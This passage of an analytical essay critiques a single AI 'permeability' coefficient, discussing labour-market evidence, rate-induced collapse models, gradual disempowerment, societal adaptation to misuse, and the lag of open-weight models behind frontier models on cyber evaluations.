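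Expectations about AI can have effects before any system does. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms train fewer people for a task that looks likely to be automated and young people choose other careers, making automation more necessary later. If medical students had taken Hinton's advice in 2016, hospitals might now be short of radiologists because of a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Investors act on forecasts too. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion. Not all of that is for AI, but it is about four times Azhar's estimate of the AI industry's annualized revenue in June. Land and turbines are being ordered ahead of the use that is supposed to pay for them.

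Even a belief about AI can be enough to affect society. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "liar's dividend". Once voters think they can't tell fake recordings from real ones, a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake, even if nobody has made any fakes.

Misuse needs users, but too few for any survey to find. Suppose 100 million people use a model and 20 of them want to attack a water company. A check that excludes 19 of those 20 lowers adoption by about 0.00002% but removes most of the danger. Doubling the number of ordinary users would then barely change the danger.

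### Two groups and their average

Suppose two equally large groups have permeabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and strain begins when pressure reaches 0.6. When the technology curve is at its maximum of 1, the average pressure is 0.5, which predicts no strain. But the pressure on the first group is 0.9, and on Kim's curve it would have passed 0.6 after a year and a half.

If strain is the amount by which pressure exceeds 0.6, the correct average is

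½ · (0.9 − 0.6) + ½ · 0 = 0.15

while the average pressure gives zero. The mistake can also go the other way. With a threshold of 0.4, the average suggests that everyone is under strain, although half the population has hardly noticed anything. A small group is even easier to miss. If only 5% of people have a permeability of 0.9 and the rest have 0.1, the average is 0.14. Reporting the share of people above the threshold would avoid all of these errors and still take only one number.

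Young workers in jobs exposed to AI may be such a group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records to compare jobs with different exposure to AI. After allowing for anything that affected a firm as a whole, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Older workers in the same occupations had no such decline. In an August 2026 update, they put the shortfall at 19% but found no widespread displacement. These findings can both be true, because if the affected group made up 2% of all workers (an invented figure), a 19% shortfall would lower total employment by less than 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the economy.

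The fall in junior employment may come more from reduced hiring than from layoffs. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment declined at American firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that didn't. This was mainly because the adopters hired fewer juniors, which would not show up in announced job cuts.

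Other researchers doubt that AI is the cause, or that the effect is large. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just as technology companies ended a hiring boom, and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in software. Controlling for each firm removes the effect of a shock to the whole company, but not of one that falls mainly on its junior programmers. In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than in earlier waves of technology, and that the change had begun before ChatGPT came out. Massenkoff and McCrory, at Anthropic, found no systematic rise in unemployment among exposed workers. They found tentative signs that young people were starting fewer jobs in exposed occupations, but the result was barely statistically significant. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found that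 employers who encouraged chatbot use had not changed their hiring.

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. A graduate who can't find a first programming job and stays at university doesn't appear in the unemployment figures, and one group of beginners is too small to change the national mix of occupations much. The payroll shortfall looks real, but its cause is still disputed. The shortfall kept widening after the Federal Reserve began cutting interest rates in September 2024, which counts somewhat against the interest-rate explanation. The evidence that AI is the cause would be stronger if the shortfall grew fastest in the firms where AI does the most work.

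### Benefits and harms on different clocks

A single α multiplies benefits and harms alike. Suppose a technology could eventually bring benefits worth 10 and harms worth 4. The net gain is then 3 at α = 0.5 and 4.8 at α = 0.8, so greater permeability always looks better. But if the harms arrive after one year and the benefits after five, society is 4 units worse off for four years before it is 6 units better off, which will matter to any government that faces an election in between.

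Benefits and harms often reach society by different routes. A new cancer drug has to pass clinical trials, while a fraudster who clones a voice needs nobody's approval. When a model finds a flaw in hospital software, an attacker might exploit it within a week. The software's maker has to write and test a repair, and the hospital has to install it on machines it can't easily switch off. If that takes eight weeks, the hospital is vulnerable for seven of them, although the same discovery will eventually make it safer. Harms can also arrive later than benefits. An office worker saves time with AI on the first day, but any loss of skill may take years to appear.

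Separate coefficients for benefits and harms would help, but they would not be independent. Bernardi and colleagues call this connection a use-misuse trade-off. A developer who removes knowledge of viruses from a model may hinder a bioterrorist, but will also hinder students and researchers who want to fight disease, so both coefficients fall. Other measures lower only the harmful one, and a model with a single α cannot show their advantage.

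### When change outruns adjustment

In Kim's model, institutions always catch up in the end. A wide gap adds to the burden but doesn't cause a breakdown. Ecologists and mathematicians have studied systems that do break down, sometimes because conditions change faster than the system can adjust. In these failures, called rate-induced transitions, the system could have lived with the same conditions if they had arrived slowly.

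*Rate-Induced Transitions in Networked Complex Adaptive Systems* (Vasconcelos, Marquitti and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes collapse caused by the speed of change from two more familiar kinds. A random shock can push a system too far from its normal state to recover, or conditions can cross a critical level beyond which the normal state no longer exists. Coral reefs illustrate the effect of speed. Corals can evolve to tolerate warmer water, so models suggest that a reef may survive a slow rise in temperature but die from a fast one of the same size.

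In their simplest model, x is how well the system works, and a healthy system in stable conditions has x = 1. The gap g is the difference between current conditions and the conditions to which the system has adapted. If conditions change at a rate r and the system adapts at a rate a (they write α, which here already means permeability), then

dg/dt = r − a·g

dx/dt = −x² + 1 − g²

Under steady change, the gap settles at r/a. A healthy state exists only if the gap is below 1, so the system survives a long period of change if r is smaller than a. The next table gives new calculations from these equations, with a = 1 per year and a system that starts healthy.

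| Total change in conditions | Time it takes | Rate (r) | Widest gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 years | 0.5 | 0.50 | Works slightly less well, then recovers |
| 6 | 3 years | 2 | 1.90 | Collapses |
| 3 | 18 months | 2 | 1.55 | Nearly fails, then recovers |

The first two rows end at the same level, so a model where pressure is αS gives them the same final pressure. The third row shows that speed alone doesn't determine the outcome, because a fast change can stop before it does permanent damage.

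Vasconcelos and colleagues then connect many such systems, each of which gets some of its ability to adapt from the others. A small regulator might borrow expertise from a large one. In their example of ten connected systems, the average adaptation rate is 1 and conditions change at a rate of 0.7. A single system that adapted at a rate of 1 would survive indefinitely. In the network, the systems with few connections adapt more slowly than average and fail first, and the better-connected ones follow because they have lost their sources of help. The average adaptation rate is therefore misleading, as average permeability is.

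The theory has hardly been tested on societies. The paper argues that financial crises, Brexit, fast-growing cities and AI could be examples of rate-induced transitions, but it doesn't estimate a or r for any of them. It claims that AI development is faster than regulators "by many orders of magnitude" without measuring the speed of either. Even for forests, a standard example in ecology, nobody had explicitly tested the idea when the paper appeared. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that scientists don't universally accept the evidence for abrupt transitions of this general kind, partly because there is too little data and no general statistical method for fitting the models.

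Testing the theory would require comparing places that went through the same total change at different speeds. For example, researchers could compare towns that lost a third of their factory jobs in three years with towns that lost a third in fifteen, and see whether the first group did worse long after the losses ended. Until someone does this for several kinds of institution, the theory is a good reason to record how fast AI use is rising as well as how high it is, but it is not evidence that any particular institution is close to collapse.

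### Effects that change the cause

The equations also assume that the system can't influence the changing conditions, but with AI it can. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, so one effect of AI slowed the next increase in capability. Revenue has the opposite effect because it helps finance the next model. Trust could have either effect, since people who see a tool work well give it more to do, while people who read about a breach may withdraw access. A single coefficient can describe the sum of these influences at one moment, but it doesn't indicate which will be stronger next year.

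*Gradual Disempowerment* describes a slower and more worrying loop, in which adoption weakens the institutions that are supposed to respond to it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments look after their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, staff government offices, and serve in the police and the army, where they can refuse orders. If AI generates most of the revenue and does most of this work, a government has less reason to listen to them. The paper compares such a government to "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to their citizens as a result.

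Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one part of society to keep another in check only moves the burden. For example, if companies replace their workers, the state can tax the companies and pay the workers. But people who once had some power over the state through their taxes would then depend on it for their income, so this would work only as long as the state continued to serve them. Meanwhile, companies that profit from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying, as tobacco companies did.

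The previous model can include the loop. An institution that adapts at a rate of 1 can survive change at a rate of 0.7. If automating its work removes the 40% of its capacity to adapt that came from experienced staff, its rate falls to 0.6 and it eventually fails. The numbers are invented, but the example shows how an office could process more cases than ever while becoming less able to change its own rules.

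Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical examples but don't test it statistically. The evidence on oil states is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and did not find that growing dependence on oil and minerals made them less democratic. Pensioners also fit the argument poorly, because they do little paid work but have great political influence through voting. Kulveit and colleagues could respond that pensioners live in states that still depend on workers, and that no state has yet been able to do without both groups.

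AI may also strengthen institutions. A regulator who can search 10,000 complaints in an afternoon will notice a new problem sooner. The effect probably depends on whether offices use the time they save to understand their work better or to get rid of the people who understand it. *Gradual Disempowerment* proposes some useful metrics, such as AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. A more direct test would be whether agencies that automate heavily take longer to change rules that have stopped working.

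### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Bernardi and colleagues ask how society can reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing what the AI can do or who has it. They divide the path to harm into five steps: development, diffusion (when people get access), use, initial harm and final impact. Most proposals for governing advanced AI concern the first two. They call measures at the later steps "adaptation", by analogy with climate policy, where building flood defences is a separate task from cutting emissions.

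One example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff, hoping to steal designs.

- **Avoidance** makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can make punishment more likely.
- **Defence** reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds. The company can train its staff and require a colleague's approval before anyone opens sensitive files.
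- **Remedy** limits the damage after a success. The company can plant false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't tell which designs to trust.

Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year, each with a 10% chance of success, and each success costs $1 million. The expected annual loss is $10 million. If each kind of measure halves a different one of these three numbers, the loss falls to $1.25 million, although the AI is as capable and available as before. The permeability for this harm has fallen by seven eighths. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because criminals who succeed less often may try more often.

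Someone has to choose these measures and keep them up to date. Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to go through a cycle of identifying risks, assessing possible responses, and putting them into practice while measuring whether they work. This cycle can be slow even when the facts are clear. With smoking, decades passed between wide understanding of the harm and effective measures. Their worked examples are meant only to show how the framework helps people find options, but they do recommend some general measures, including releasing models in stages, reporting incidents and using AI for defence. The cycle relies on capable public institutions. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI adoption could weaken those institutions when the cycle has to run fastest.

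The time available to prepare depends on how quickly a capability spreads. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a capability appearing in the best models and in widely available ones. During this period, defenders can prepare because they know what attackers will soon be able to do. Like Erdil and Besiroglu, Toner expects cheaper training to make permanent limits on access impossible, but thinks a limited delay is worthwhile.

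Developers can lengthen the buffer by postponing wide access, and researchers can lengthen it by recognising earlier that a capability is coming. If a capability spreads five months after it first appears, and testers can predict it four months before it appears, defenders have nine months instead of five. Toner warns that this may not be enough if several dangers arrive together, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous.

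The lag of open-weight models gives a rough measure of the buffer. Anyone can download and modify these models, so their developers can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. The British AI Security Institute compared leading open-weight models with older closed ones in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). Epoch AI did the same for general capability, using its ECI, and its *Open-weight models* also reports the lag on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

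| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI | Hacking, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, models up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

The buffer seems to have shortened for hacking and lengthened slightly for general capability, so a single figure for all of AI would be misleading. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is also generous to open models, because it counts an open model as having caught up unless the closed one is better by a statistically significant margin. If the open model has to score higher, the lag is six months. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn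 four months into nearly eight. AISI, however, may slightly overstate the lag, because it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models.

A buffer closes gradually. The British institute and its American counterpart tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two best models had done so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying cares more about the best attempt than the average one. However, the test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and was deliberately built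 with a way through.

Open weights don't give everyone access to a capability either, because the largest models need expensive hardware or a rented server. Toner estimates that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster often becomes possible on a high-end gaming chip after a couple of years. Defenders therefore have a few months before well-organised criminals get a capability and perhaps two years before almost anyone does.

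A few months is enough time to repair known flaws in important software, but far too little to pass a law on the EU's timetable or to carry out many of the measures Toner sketches against pandemics, such as developing new kinds of vaccine. Work on those has to start before anyone has demonstrated the danger. If AISI's lag holds, open-weight equivalents of the powerful hacking models of April 2026 would arrive sometime between August and November. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will match that jump in capability on schedule.

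### What one number can still do

Adding everything discussed here to Kim's equation would require an adaptation rate, at least two feedback loops, a date when each capability spreads, and separate coefficients for groups, benefits and harms. Researchers have measured almost none of these. Someone who can choose eight unmeasured numbers can produce nearly any forecast, and readers will find it harder to identify and challenge the choice responsible than they would with a single α.

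A single factor is also adequate for some purposes, such as setting a limit or forecasting a few months ahead. Assuming that firms automate every task AI could affect raises Acemoglu's ten-year productivity gain to 2.9%, so if his other inputs are right, faster adoption alone can't produce explosive growth. The July value of α was about 2.5 percentage points off the Census figure for early October, which is close enough for deciding how many training courses to offer, for example.

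Anyone who publishes an α should say which outcome, population, dates and capability scale it refers to, and what decision it is for. "0.25 for American firms reporting any use of AI in early October 2026, on Kim's curve" is usable, but it doesn't measure harm, and it doesn't apply to beginners in jobs exposed to AI or to 2030.

To check whether a single factor is enough, split it and see whether the decision changes. Suppose an insurance regulator has two regional offices, and AI could generate up to 500 complaints a month in each region. With permeabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the offices receive 450 and 50. The average of 0.5 gives the correct total of 500, which is enough to set the national budget for handling complaints. But if each office can handle only 300 a month, a regulator using the average would expect 250 at each and miss that the first office will fall behind by 150 every month.
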